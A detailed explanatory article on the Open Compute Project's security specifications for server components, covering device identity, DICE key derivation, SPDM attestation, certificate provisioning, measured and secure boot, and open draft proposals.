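# Open Compute Project specifications for device identity, attestation, secure boot and ownership transfer

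## What are the Open Compute Project's security specifications for?

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry body that publishes shared designs for data centre hardware. Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded it in 2011. Its Security Project writes specifications for the processors, accelerators, network cards and drives inside a server. The specifications cover how each device proves its identity, reports the firmware it runs, blocks unauthorised firmware and passes to a new owner. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes firmware as software stored in a device's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

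A cloud server contains a lot of firmware, because its accelerators, network cards and drives come from different suppliers and each runs its own. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, estimated that a system may contain tens or hundreds of programmable microcontrollers. Much of this firmware has more privilege than the operating system. An attacker who alters it can hide malware where ordinary security software does not look, or permanently disable the machine.

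A purchase contract records what a supplier promised to deliver, so a buyer cannot use it to learn what these devices run today. Each device goes through manufacture, testing, shipping and installation, then years of updates, and someone with access at any of those points may be able to rewrite its memory. Palmer (2023), in *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, gives examples of what a cloud company needs to know and had no standard, automated way to find out: whether a network adapter still has its maker's original firmware, whether a memory controller has the latest security patch, and which country's certified cryptographic algorithms a storage unit uses. Kelly, in *Hardware Secure Boot*, adds that signed reports from the devices are not enough, because unauthorised code can do damage as soon as it runs.

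The Security Project has worked since 2018 on what the Open Compute Project (OCP) describes as a common set of security designs, so that other hardware projects need not each invent their own. Lagar-Cavilla (2022), in *Setting the Security Standard for OCP Hardware*, argued that existing standards bodies each handle a part (protocols, security chips, cryptography, storage) and that only OCP combines the parts into a system. Lagar-Cavilla represented the project within OCP, so the claim that only OCP does this should be treated with some caution. Still, the documents do mostly select and tighten other bodies' standards, and their contributors include large buyers of servers (Google, Microsoft, Facebook) as well as chip makers such as Intel and Broadcom.

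### Four terms from cryptography

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length value calculated from data of any length. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Kelly requires hashes of at least 384 bits, so a verifier can compare as few as 48 bytes instead of many megabytes of firmware. In these specifications, a **measurement** is usually a hash of firmware or of a security-relevant setting.

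A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The signer hashes the firmware and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this firmware. The check doesn't assure quality, because a maker can sign firmware that is full of bugs.

A public key doesn't show whose it is, so the checker also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given device or organisation. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on, forming a **certificate chain** that ends at a root key the checker already trusts. In Palmer's scheme, the device's identity key certifies the key that signs the device's reports, and the company that provisioned the device certifies the identity key.

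The checks inside a device also need a starting point. Typically, code in read-only memory checks the first changeable program, which checks the next. Nothing checks the read-only code itself. That code and the hardware around it form the **root of trust**, and any flaw in it affects every later check.

### Roots of trust for the platform and its components

OCP's model has two kinds. A component root of trust sits in or beside one device, such as a network card, and checks that device's firmware. The platform root of trust serves the whole server. OCP's documents call them the AC RoT and the PA RoT. In the blog post that introduced the first specifications, Open Compute Project described how they work together when a server starts:

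1. Each component verifies the signature on its own firmware and checks the signer against a policy that the system's owner has set.
2. The platform root of trust requests measurements from every component, along with proof of the component's unique identity.
3. It compares the measurements with a policy that lists acceptable values.

When all three steps succeed, OCP considers the platform secured.

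Neither kind has to be a separate chip. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021) allows a dedicated chip such as Titan or Cerberus, a block inside a larger chip, or a combination. The baseboard management controller, the small computer through which operators run a server remotely, can also fill the platform role if it meets the same security standard as a dedicated chip. The circulated version of the overview is a first draft, with editors' notes and "TODO" marks where the platform requirements and the glossary should be. It is good evidence of how the group was thinking in 2021, but it does not set rules.

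### Secure boot and measured boot

Under secure boot, a device checks each piece of code before running it, for instance by verifying an approved signer's signature, and does not run code that fails. In Kelly's account, a recovery policy then determines what happens next, so a failed check need not leave the device unusable. Under measured boot, the device hashes each piece of code as it loads and later reports the hashes to a verifier, the system that evaluates them. Measured boot does not block any code, and the code has usually run by the time the device reports the hashes. Kelly avoids the common terms "verified boot" and "trusted boot" because people understand them differently.

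A server needs both secure boot and measured boot. Suppose a network card loads an old version of its firmware with a known security hole. The maker signed that version, so the signature is valid, and the card will run it unless it also enforces a minimum version. But the old version's hash differs from that of the repaired version, so a verifier can detect it and start an update. *Common Security Threats v1.0* (Edery, 2020) lists both attestation (the signed report of measurements) and blocking old versions at boot as defences against this threat. Measured boot also depends on secure boot. Malicious code that runs before the device takes its first measurement can falsify the later ones, so Andersen and Edery want secure boot to hold at least up to that point.

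### What OCP takes from NIST

Andersen and Edery name NIST's Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, as the basis for OCP's specifications. NIST published it in May 2018, a year after Regenscheid's public draft. It has three principles, each with its own root of trust:

- **Protection** keeps firmware and critical data intact, for example by checking that an update is authentic before the device installs it. The root of trust for update does this.
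- **Detection** finds firmware or critical data that someone or something has changed. Regenscheid's draft spoke only of corruption. The wording that Andersen and Edery give for the 2018 publication adds any other departure from an authorised state, which would seem to take in a security setting that an intruder has switched off without damaging anything. This is the job of the root of trust for detection.
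- **Recovery** restores firmware and critical data after such a finding, or when an authorised party forces it. The root of trust for recovery carries it out.

One physical root of trust can fill all three roles. NIST also allows for devices too simple to fill some of them. It calls such a device a symbiont and the device that helps it a host, and the two may meet the guidelines jointly. This is hard to reconcile with OCP's starting point that every device must have its own root of trust. Andersen and Edery's draft includes the NIST passage on symbionts under a "TODO" but doesn't explain how OCP would treat them.

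Lagar-Cavilla matched the OCP documents to the three principles: secure boot to protection, attestation to detection, and the planned recovery specification to recovery. The match is loose, because NIST's example of protection is a check on updates, while Kelly's document mainly governs a check at every start. Kelly warns against relying on an update check that exists only in firmware, because an attacker can exploit a bug in that firmware to install something that survives a restart. OCP planned a separate document on secure updates to cover NIST's root of trust for update. Ownership transfer matches none of the three principles. Andersen and Edery tie it to resale. A customer wants a server to run only firmware that the customer has authorised, and later wants to sell the server.

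It is less clear whether attestation to an outside verifier comes from NIST or OCP. The detection guidelines in Regenscheid's draft have headings for corrupted code and corrupted critical data, but the draft has no heading for attestation. This suggests that OCP added it, although headings are weak evidence because the guidelines beneath them could still call for a report. For OCP, Palmer explicitly requires every attester (the device that reports on itself) to answer the platform's requests for signed measurements.

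OCP is less consistent about reports that leave the server. Andersen and Edery place a server's report to an external management system out of scope and leave it to existing methods such as the Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip. But their draft also includes a design in which the management controller only relays requests from an outside verifier to each component, and Palmer lets a trusted external service act as the verifier. OCP's rules therefore allow a component to report to a system outside the server, but they don't define the format of the server's own report.

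### SPDM, DICE and the token format

OCP's specifications take many of their mechanisms from two outside standards. A verifier uses messages defined by the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, to authenticate a device and request its measurements. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) covers where a device's keys come from. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2018) describes how a device computes an identity value from its unique secret and the code it is about to run, so different code produces a different value. Palmer makes DICE optional. Lagar-Cavilla asked drive makers in 2022 to use SPDM 1.2 or later. OCP's newer text on identity provisioning builds on version 1.3, which is also the minimum for OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for roots of trust.

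A third standard, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), covers the form of the report by defining a general format for signed claims about a device. The internet standards body IETF issued it in April 2025. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* narrows that format so that a verifier can read evidence from a hard drive and an accelerator in the same way.

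### Which documents are finished

The Open Compute Project announced version 1.0 of its first security specifications on 10 November 2020. A copy of the project's *Security* wiki page, with a list of meetings that ends in February 2023, lists three of the documents below as approved white papers and includes recovery and ownership transfer among the works in progress.

| Document | Version | Date | Status |
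|---|---|---|---|
| Common Security Threats | 1.0 | 15 November 2020 | Approved white paper |
| Hardware Secure Boot | 1.0 | Undated; announced November 2020 | Approved white paper |
| Attestation of System Components | 1.0 | 4 November 2020 | Approved white paper |
| Attestation of System Components | 1.1 | 10 June 2023 | Marked "initial"; since moved to OCP's GitHub repository |
| Device identity provisioning | None given | Undated | Draft with unwritten sections |
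| OCP profile for the Entity Attestation Token | 1.0 | Undated | Carries a version number; approval not stated |
| Recovery | None given | February 2023 (wiki) | In progress at that date |
| Ownership transfer | None given | February 2023 (wiki) | In progress at that date |

The Open Compute Project's identity provisioning text is missing substantial parts. It describes how a device requests a certificate for one of its keys, but the sections on discovering which keys a device has and on confidential computing each contain only a "TODO".

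### The compliance badges

With the first specifications, OCP announced badges in three grades, which it expected to introduce during 2021. Bronze required the mandatory features for secure boot and attestation, plus a statement of the threats the vendor had addressed. Silver also required the vendor to implement platform recovery and open parts of its solution to the community. Gold added the optional features and required the vendor to publish all its root-of-trust firmware as open source. Vendors applied by filling in a questionnaire that Edery included in the threats document, writing a paragraph or two on how the product dealt with each threat.

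The grades had changed by September 2021, when Andersen and Edery described silver as also covering secure updates and the recommended features, with source code available to customers. They described gold as requiring formal certification under programmes such as FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic modules.

By 2022 OCP had dropped the badges. "Nobody wanted anything but gold", Lagar-Cavilla explained, and one set of requirements did not suit every kind of product. OCP had encouraged the demand for gold by saying in its 2020 announcement that it looked forward to many platforms pursuing it. OCP instead made a security section mandatory in each product specification, so its writers could fit the requirements to the product's use. This gives designers more freedom, but a buyer who wants to compare a drive with a network card now has to read two sets of requirements instead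 of comparing their badges.

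## How does a component prove which device it is?

A device proves which device it is by signing a fresh challenge with a private key that no other device should have. A serial number can identify a network card but can't prove which card it is, because anyone who reads the number can program it into another card. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, defines a device identity as a value with a credential that authenticates it. In OCP's specifications, the value is the public key that matches the device's private key, and the credential is a certificate.

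### From the device secret to the maker's certificate

Palmer describes a chain of keys that starts from one random value inside the device:

1. The **unique device secret** (UDS) is that random value. Only the device's key generation function may read it.
2. From the secret, this function produces the **device identity key**, a key pair that Palmer likens to a "trustworthy serial number".
3. The company that provisions the device, usually its maker, signs a certificate for the public half of the identity key.
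4. The device generates an **attestation key** and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. The attestation key then signs the device's evidence.

A verifier follows these certificates back to the maker's root key, then sends a challenge for the device to sign. Certificates are public, so an impostor can copy all of a genuine device's certificates, but it can't sign the challenge without the device's private key.

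The device owner may replace the attestation key. Palmer discourages any change to the identity key and allows only the provisioning company to change it. An owner can therefore replace the attestation key without breaking the device's link to its maker.

Palmer is not quite consistent about whether a device's identity key can change. The requirements call for an immutable identity key in every device, but an earlier passage describes devices that would seem to break this rule, because their identity key changes with their first mutable firmware (the first code that an update can replace).

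### Three ways to provision a device

A new device has no certified key, so it can't yet prove its identity by answering a challenge. Palmer requires a trusted facility with a secure channel to the device, so the maker's certificate depends on the factory's security. The company that provisions the device must report which of three permitted methods it used.

| Method | Exposure | Factory speed |
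|---|---|---|
| The device generates the secret and the identity key | Only the public key leaves the device | Slowest, because the device does the work and the certificate authority waits for its public key |
| The company injects the secret and the device derives the key | A thief could copy the secret at the factory | Faster, with no need for a certificate authority on the production line |
| The company injects both | A thief could copy the secret or the private key | The company can create the key and its certificate together, without waiting for the device |

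Palmer recommends that each device generate both values, but doesn't require it. Injecting only the secret may be little safer than injecting both. In Palmer's diagram of that method, the company and the device both derive the same identity key from the secret, so anyone who stole the secret could probably derive the key too.

Another argument for injection, besides speed, is that an external random number generator can be tested more extensively. A weak generator inside a device can pass tests on that device alone, even though a batch of such devices would fail when tested together. Palmer cites a 2013 paper by Bernstein and colleagues on factoring the RSA keys of certified smart cards. Buyers of devices that generate their own secrets therefore have reason to ask how the maker tested the generator.

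### How DICE ties a key to the code

A maker can derive a device's keys from the secret alone or follow DICE, which also takes in the device's code. The August 2024 revision of the Trusted Computing Group's hardware requirements lists what the DICE engine, a part of the root of trust, does at each reset:

1. It measures the code that will run immediately after it. It may also measure hardware state and configuration.
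2. It combines the unique device secret with the measurement in a one-way function. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI), which the device must keep secret despite the name.
3. It blocks access to the unique device secret until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It starts the measured code and passes it the CDI.

The maker chooses the one-way function. The Trusted Computing Group gives two options, in which H is a hash, || joins two values, and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key:

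`CDI = H(UDS || H(code))`

`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(code))`

HMAC protects the secret better than a plain hash does. It provides as many bits of security as the hash's output has, while the plain hash provides about half as many. For a 384-bit hash, HMAC provides 384 bits of security and the plain hash about 192.

Later layers of firmware repeat the process. As Google's *Open Profile for DICE* explains, each one uses the current CDI in place of the unique device secret. If layer 0 is the code that runs straight after DICE, then with HMAC the next step is:

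`CDI for layer 1 = HMAC(CDI for layer 0, H(layer 1 code))`

According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, each layer certifies a key for the next layer, then erases its own CDI and private key.

If malware replaces layer 1, layer 0 measures different code and so computes a different CDI, from which the malware can derive only a different key. The malware can't recover the old key because layer 0 has erased the values needed to derive it. Layer 0 may still certify the new key, so a verifier has to check the measurements as well as the certificate chain. Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security* points out that the keys of all later layers also change, even if their own code is the same.

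A legitimate patch changes the keys in the same way. If the patch changes an upper layer, the layer beneath can certify the new key. If it changes layer 0, the device's outermost identity may change, and an outside authority may have to certify the device again.

The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges two weaknesses in DICE. The DICE engine does not measure itself, and the CDI should stay the same when the manufacturer updates the engine, so customers have to trust the manufacturer's update process. A bug can also leak the CDI, which may let an attacker impersonate the device. Updating the measured code fixes this by producing a new CDI.

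### First measured code and first mutable code

The abbreviation FMC has two meanings in these documents. The Trusted Computing Group once used it for "first mutable code", the code that runs immediately after DICE. It changed the term to "first measured code" because that code may be stored in read-only memory, which can't be updated. The Open Compute Project's identity provisioning draft still uses FMC for first mutable code.

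FMC can mean "first measured code", as the Trusted Computing Group uses it, or "first mutable code", and the two can be different pieces of code in one device. In Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into larger chips, the first measured code is the read-only memory, which holds the initial device identity key (IDevID) that the vendor certifies. The first mutable code runs later, so updating it doesn't change that key. Someone who read FMC in the Trusted Computing Group's sense would expect the key to change.

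### Why an operator issues its own certificate

Palmer lets a device owner certify the identity key, but a device may lack room for both the owner's certificate chain and the maker's. If the owner's chain replaces the maker's, the device has to go back to the provisioning company to regain its original state. The Open Compute Project's draft lets a device serve several PKI owners at once. The vendor, the operator and a tenant can each choose one of the device's keys and certify it under their own root.

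An operator with accelerators, drives and network cards from many vendors can then check them all against one root key. If an attacker later compromised a vendor's certificate authority and certified counterfeits, verifiers that trust only the operator's root would reject the counterfeits and still accept the genuine devices the operator had already certified.

This protection doesn't apply if an attacker compromised the vendor before the operator issued its own certificate. The operator normally relies on the vendor's certificate to decide that a new device is genuine, so it may certify a counterfeit, which its own verifiers will then trust. The draft notes that operators may be able to use other signals of authenticity besides the vendor's certificate when they certify a device.

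An operator can also guard against theft of the unique device secret before delivery, which is a particular concern if the maker injected the secret. Caliptra has fuses that the operator can program with random bits when the device arrives. Its local device identity key (LDevID) depends on both the secret and these bits, so a thief who has only the secret can't derive the key.

### Which certificates survive a change of code

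Suppose an operator programs the fuses in an accelerator and certifies the key that depends on the secret and the fuses. A tenant then leases the accelerator and certifies a different key, which also depends on the owner's configuration and the first mutable code. The accelerator is running version A of that code at the time.

| Event | Operator's certificate | Tenant's certificate |
|---|---|---|
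| The tenant certifies its key under version A | Works | Works |
| The operator installs version B | Works | Stops working |
| The operator reinstalls version A | Works | Works again |

The operator's key stays the same under version B because it doesn't depend on the code. The tenant's key does, so the accelerator derives a different one and can't sign with the key that the tenant certified. Reinstalling version A restores the old inputs and therefore the tenant's original key. A change to the owner's configuration would affect the tenant's certificate in the same way.

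The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation and distinguishes it from revocation. In revocation, the issuer decides to withdraw a certificate, for example by adding it to a published list, and the withdrawal applies whatever code the device runs. Deactivation happens automatically when the input changes and ends if the input changes back. If version A has a security hole, the tenant can't rely on deactivation to keep version A out, because anyone who reinstalls it also makes the certificate usable again. The tenant has to revoke the certificate separately, which the draft doesn't cover.

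When the accelerator's signature verifies under the tenant's certificate, the tenant can infer that the configuration and first mutable code are the same as when the certificate was issued. Every update to that code therefore requires a new certificate. The tenant can't infer anything about firmware that loads later unless the chosen key also depends on that firmware.

### Why SPDM's certificate request is not enough

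Before certifying a key, an operator needs to know that the key belongs to the device. SPDM's GET_CSR command asks a device for a certificate signing request, which contains a public key and a signature by the matching private key. The signature shows that the sender holds the private key, but not which device the sender is.

An attacker who controls the path between the operator and a network card could intercept the command, generate a new key pair and return a correctly signed certificate request for it. If the operator had no other check, it would issue a certificate that let the attacker pose as the card.

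Palmer requires devices that support SPDM 1.2 to support GET_CSR, and allows a certificate signing request with no real signature. A separate rule reduces the risk by requiring the vendor's certificate chain to cover the key in the request, directly or indirectly. An operator could therefore look for the key in a chain it has already checked. But GET_CSR has no field for a random value to show that the reply is new.

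The Open Compute Project's criticism concerns GET_CSR in SPDM 1.3. DMTF's newer version of the standard, *DSP0274 1.4.0*, dates from May 2025. OCP contributors were still developing their own command a year later, which suggests they did not think version 1.4 had fixed the problem.

### OCP's signed request

The command in OCP's draft is GET_ENVELOPE_SIGNED_CSR. It puts the certificate request inside an Entity Attestation Token and has the device sign the token with an attestation key that already has a certificate:

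1. The operator sends the number of the key it wants to certify, the certificate slot whose attestation key should sign, and a nonce. The nonce is a 32-byte value that should be random, so that nobody can answer with an old reply.
2. The device builds a certificate request containing the chosen public key.
3. It places the request in a token with the same nonce and a list of derivation attributes. The attributes identify the inputs to the key, with codes for the owner's fuses, first mutable code, later mutable code and a key that the owner has provisioned.
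4. It signs the token and attaches the attestation key's certificate chain.
5. The operator checks the chain, signature and nonce. It can also use the attributes to confirm that the key depends on the inputs it wants, and then issue the certificate.

Some devices can't use certain keys to sign their own requests. The draft gives Caliptra's LDevID as an example. A likely reason is that DICE requires each layer to erase its private key before the next layer starts, so the key may be gone by the time an operator's command arrives. For these keys, the device fills the signature field of the inner request with zeros and signs only the token. The operator then has a signed statement from the device that the key is its own, but no direct proof that the device can use the private key.

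An IETF draft, *Use of Remote Attestation with Certificate Signing Requests*, addresses a similar problem in the opposite way, by placing evidence inside the certificate request. An ordinary certificate authority might find that easier to adopt because it already accepts such requests. OCP's version instead reuses a token format that its verifiers need anyway.

The January 2026 text of OCP's draft contains errors that affect anyone building a device from it. The prose puts the command code in the first byte of the message, but the accompanying table puts a version number there and the command code in the second byte. The prose also makes the nonce mandatory, while the token's formal definition makes it optional. The token's signature appears to be optional too. If an operator left it out for a key that can't sign its own request, nothing in the reply would be signed.

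### Installing and selecting a certificate

The operator installs its certificate with another SPDM command, SET_CERTIFICATE, which writes it to one of SPDM's eight numbered slots in the device. When a verifier later asks for evidence, it names a slot, and the device answers using a key whose certificates lead to that slot's PKI owner. The Open Compute Project's draft covers installation and selection in a sentence each, followed by "TODO".

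CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* describes the procedure for Caliptra, which the alliance hosts. By default, slot 0 holds the vendor's fixed certificate, slot 2 the owner's and slot 3 the tenant's. The operator first has the device attest with the vendor's slot, then obtains the signed request, issues a certificate and installs it in slot 2. Finally, the operator reads back the installed chain to check it and uses the new slot for attestation.

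The scheme needs SPDM 1.3 or later, because the device must support several key pairs in one connection. Palmer's minimum is version 1.2, so a device can meet OCP's attestation requirements but not be able to serve several PKI owners in this way.

SET_CERTIFICATE also needs access control. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker could otherwise install a false certificate, block a legitimate owner's slot or wear out the flash memory with repeated writes. Caliptra therefore checks that each request comes from the party entitled to that slot, using credentials defined in a separate DMTF authorisation specification. CHIPS Alliance considered the simpler method of installing certificates in a secure facility and then locking the device, but rejected it because the device may later change hands and because tenants usually install their certificates once the server is in a production data centre.

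### Proposed changes to the draft

Fabrizio Damato of AMD, a contributor to the draft, has proposed text for several of the unwritten parts in two pull requests, which are changes submitted for OCP's approval. Pull request 75, *Device Identity Provisioning* (fdamato, 2025), dates from October 2025 and was still open in March 2026. It sets out a full provisioning sequence and a command for finding out which slot belongs to which party. It also proposes OCP_SET_ENDORSEMENT, which installs a certificate by naming the party, so the operator does not need to know the slot number. One reviewer's comment left open whether OCP would adopt this command or keep SET_CERTIFICATE. The same reviewer asked for the text to state that the operator supplies only the part of the chain from its root to the device's identity certificate, and that the device must add the certificates for its firmware keys.

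In May 2026, Damato (2026) proposed in pull request 98 to *device-identity-provisioning* that GET_ENVELOPE_SIGNED_CSR be renamed GET_ATTESTED_CSR and also used for key discovery. An operator would send key number 0, which no real key uses, and receive a signed list of the device's keys with the inputs to each. After review, Damato required a signature in every reply and lengthened the example nonces to 32 bytes. A reviewer also corrected an example that wrongly gave first mutable code as the source of the IDevID key, which comes from the unique device secret. The pull request was still open in June.

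Caliptra's documentation already relies on parts of both proposals. CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide uses the slot-mapping command from pull request 75, and the Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* uses the name "attested CSR" from pull request 98. OCP's January 2026 text does not define the slot-mapping command, so an operator needs another source to write software that uses it.

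## How does a server check what its components are running?

A network card with a certified key can sign a report on its own firmware. The server then has to establish that the report is genuine and decide whether to use the card. Palmer describes the sequence:

1. The platform finds the card and adds it to an inventory, which also lists components that can't attest.
2. It asks which authentication and attestation functions the card supports. In SPDM, the messages GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS do this.
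3. It collects the certificate chain for the card's attestation key and verifies it back to the root key of the company that provisioned the card.
4. It sends a challenge with a new random value and checks the card's signature on the reply.
5. It requests the card's measurements and checks the signature on them.
6. It compares the measurements with **reference values**, which are the measurements it expects from approved firmware and settings.
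7. It admits the card, repairs it, isolates it or disables it.

To save time, a platform may store a hash of a chain it has verified and skip step 3 when the same hash appears again. A card that presents a copied chain would pass step 3 even without this shortcut, but it would fail step 4 because it lacks the private key.

Palmer makes step 6 optional, so a server could follow every mandatory rule and still admit a card without comparing its measurements with anything. OCP's 2020 announcement, however, treated that comparison as a condition for a secure platform.

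### Holding the data bus in reset

Many cards connect to the server through PCIe, a data bus that often lets a card read and write the server's memory directly. A platform may therefore hold the card's PCIe interface in reset during the checks. The card's processor starts and responds to the checks over a separate connection, and the platform releases the interface once the card passes.

Palmer recommends that a device be able to report its capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power, even with the main bus in reset. Some devices can't do this, mainly older ones and those without their own flash memory. The platform has to query them later in the boot or list them in advance as exceptions. Another option is to start every device normally but keep the whole server out of production until the checks finish.

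### What to measure and what to leave out

Measurements must cover everything that affects the device's security, including code, security state and configuration. They must leave out settings that don't affect security and data that changes often. If a card hashed its error log together with its firmware, every new log entry would change the hash, and the platform might reject a healthy card.

Some cases are harder to decide. Palmer's example is the serial number in a flash chip. Measuring it can reveal that an attacker has swapped the chip, but a legitimate repair would also change the serial number.

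NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what the ConnectX-8 network card measures, including hashes of firmware and configuration, version numbers, security version numbers and the status of debug tokens, which unlock debug functions. NVIDIA publishes reference values for most of these measurements. It publishes none for the hash of card-specific configuration, presumably because no single value would match every card. Palmer's rule is to keep unstable data out of the measurements. NVIDIA's card reports some unstable data, but the verifier has no reference value to compare it with, which should prevent the same false alarms.

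### Combining measurements in one register

A device can combine several measurements in one register. Palmer gives this rule, in which || joins two values:

`new value = Hash(old value || input)`

A reset sets the register to zeros, and the device must then record the reset itself. If the card records its firmware next, the register changes twice:

`value 1 = Hash(zeros || reset event)`

`value 2 = Hash(value 1 || firmware hash)`

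A verifier that knows both inputs can calculate value 2. Different firmware, or the same inputs in another order, would give a different result. Malware that starts later can add inputs, but it has no practical way to find one that restores value 2. Each input must be as long as the hash's output, which prevents an attack that relies on inputs of varying length.

The final value in the register doesn't show which input was wrong, so a device may also keep a log of the inputs. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and if someone has altered an entry, the result won't match the register.

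### Code that changes after the check

If a card hashes the firmware in an external flash chip, then reads the chip again to run the code, an attacker who controls the chip could supply approved firmware for the hash and malware for the second read. Palmer therefore wants the device to validate external firmware on every read. The danger is greatest for devices that run code directly from flash or have little memory. A device that loads its firmware in pieces has to verify each piece before running it.

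Debug functions can also undermine a correct measurement, because they may let someone read memory, bypass secure boot or load untrusted firmware. A device has to record in its measurements and logs that they were activated. Debug mode should be able to add to the measurements but not clear or rewrite them. Where fuses or board settings enable a test interface, hardware alone must detect this, so compromised firmware can't hide it.

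Resets need their own rules because they clear the registers. If malware could clear them without restarting the system they describe, it could keep running and enter the measurements of approved firmware. Palmer forbids any design in which software alone can clear the registers without that restart. After a reset, the device must notify the platform through a signal or counter, and the two must repeat the whole attestation. A device may also count its boots to expose unexpected resets, but some devices restart in certain power states, so a high count isn't always suspicious.

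### The SPDM profile

Palmer's version 1.1 added a profile for devices that use SPDM. Its main requirements are:

- SPDM 1.2 or later.
- The capabilities to supply certificates, answer challenges and return fresh measurements.
- The commands GET_CERTIFICATE and GET_MEASUREMENTS, GET_CSR and SET_CERTIFICATE for provisioning, and CHUNK_SEND and CHUNK_GET for long messages.
- Evidence in the form of an Entity Attestation Token (EAT) or an SPDM evidence manifest. A device that doesn't provide a measurement manifest puts the token in SPDM measurement block 0xF0.

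The profile still contains older material. Its capability table is based on SPDM 1.1, and the summary of requirements at the end allows version 1.0. The table of required commands omits CHALLENGE, although another rule requires every device to answer challenges.

The capability table in the newer text in OCP's GitHub repository lets a device return cached measurements. The device can sign a new random value together with a hash it calculated at boot, so caching doesn't let it replay an old report. In January 2026, Damato's pull request 89, *Addressing Note on Attestation of System Components* (fdamato, 2026), included text that would have let devices recalculate the hashes where a token has to be fresh. A reviewer called this an "anti-pattern", and Damato agreed to remove the text. A likely reason for the objection is that the boot-time hash describes the code the device loaded, while a new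 hash of the flash chip might describe an update waiting for the next restart.

The pull request would also remove the option of exchanging capabilities through the Cerberus protocol and require every device to supply an EAT. The device could return the token through a new GET_EAT command or in measurement block 0xFD. A separate Open Compute Project proposal defines GET_EAT. In the request, the verifier sends a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes and names the certificate slot whose key should sign the token.

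Pull request 89 was still open in June 2026. If OCP adopts it, a verifier that looks for the token only in block 0xF0, as version 1.1 specifies, won't find one in block 0xFD.

### The token and its reference values

The Open Compute Project's EAT profile uses the token mainly as a signed wrapper for measurements. It makes four claims mandatory:

- The nonce shows that the device made the token in reply to this request.
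- The debug status shows whether debugging is enabled.
- The profile identifier shows which rules the token follows.
- The measurements claim contains the evidence about firmware, hardware and settings.

The measurements use a format from the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024). An entry for firmware can include its name, vendor, model, version, security version number and hash. Makers can publish reference values in a matching format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), so a verifier can compare the two field by field. DMTF's *SPDM Support for EAT* (2024) notes that a verifier may have to translate ordinary SPDM measurements before comparing them. An operator with cards from ten vendors might need several translators.

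An optional claim gives the location of the reference values. The verifier must check who signed those values, because a compromised card could otherwise point to a file that lists the card's malware as approved.

The profile's text makes two other claims optional, the issuer and the token's unique identifier, but its formal definition doesn't mark them as optional. Software built strictly from that definition would reject a token with only the four mandatory claims.

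### What valid evidence does not prove

A matching hash shows that a card loaded the expected firmware, but that firmware may have security flaws. An attacker who exploits one while the card is running may leave the measured code unchanged, so the hash still matches. The Open Compute Project's threats document relies on secure development and patching for such flaws. A correctly signed Entity Attestation Token (EAT) doesn't prove that the device protects its key well, because Lundblade and colleagues set no minimum level of security for whatever issues the token.

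The Open Compute Project's profile has an optional claim that points the verifier to outside approvals, such as those under OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). Under S.A.F.E., an approved laboratory reviews a product's design and source code, and a short report becomes public. A reviewed product can still have vulnerabilities, so the buyer has to judge whether they matter for the intended use. The buyer also has to confirm that the laboratory reviewed the same firmware that the card now reports.

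The result also depends on the operator's policy. Palmer mentions accepting a device on first use and then expecting the same measurements each time. If a card arrived with malware, this policy would accept the malware and reject the card after someone removed it. Operators must also decide whether to admit devices that can't attest, and what to do with a card whose certificate expired in a warehouse.

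### Three arrangements for checking a server

Andersen and Edery describe three arrangements, which differ in when the check happens and which system the operator has to trust.

| Arrangement | How it works | Where it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before components start | The platform root of trust holds each component in reset until it has the component's measurements | Components that can attest while in reset | Makes the early boot more complex |
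| Aggregate after boot | The platform root of trust collects measurements from running components, then judges them or reports them to an outside verifier | Components that can't attest while in reset | A compromised component may already have done damage |
| Relay to an outside verifier | The management controller passes challenges to each component and returns the signed answers | Servers where no single part is both trusted and connected to every component | The controller must be able to reach every component, and can block answers |

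In the relay arrangement, the operator doesn't need to trust the management controller to relay responses unaltered, because any change would invalidate the component's signature. The controller could still send the challenge to a healthy card in another server and return that card's valid response. The verifier can detect this only if it has a record of which individual card belongs in which server.

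### Implementations

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes how Google uses the relay arrangement. Google signs a policy for each machine that lists the unique identity, firmware version and expected measurements of every root of trust that takes measurements. Even a healthy card would therefore fail the check if it were moved to another server. Google stores the signed policy on the machine, so the verifier doesn't depend on a central database. The job scheduler challenges the machine before sending it any work or user data.

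If a machine fails, Google withholds customer jobs and tries to reinstall its software automatically. Most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, so Google stops a rollout when failures rise. A mismatch is therefore more likely to come from an operator's own mistake than from an attack. Google's experience supports the arrangement but doesn't demonstrate conformance with OCP's profile, because Google collects the measurements through internal interfaces.

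OpenPRoT, the open firmware project, requires its design to align with Palmer's version 1.1. Its *SPDM* page adopts the profile's commands and block 0xF0 but gives no test results. That page sets SPDM 1.2 as the minimum, while the *Attestation* page refers to version 1.3 or later. The *Attestation* page's sections on evidence formats, reference values and the local verifier each contain only a "TODO".

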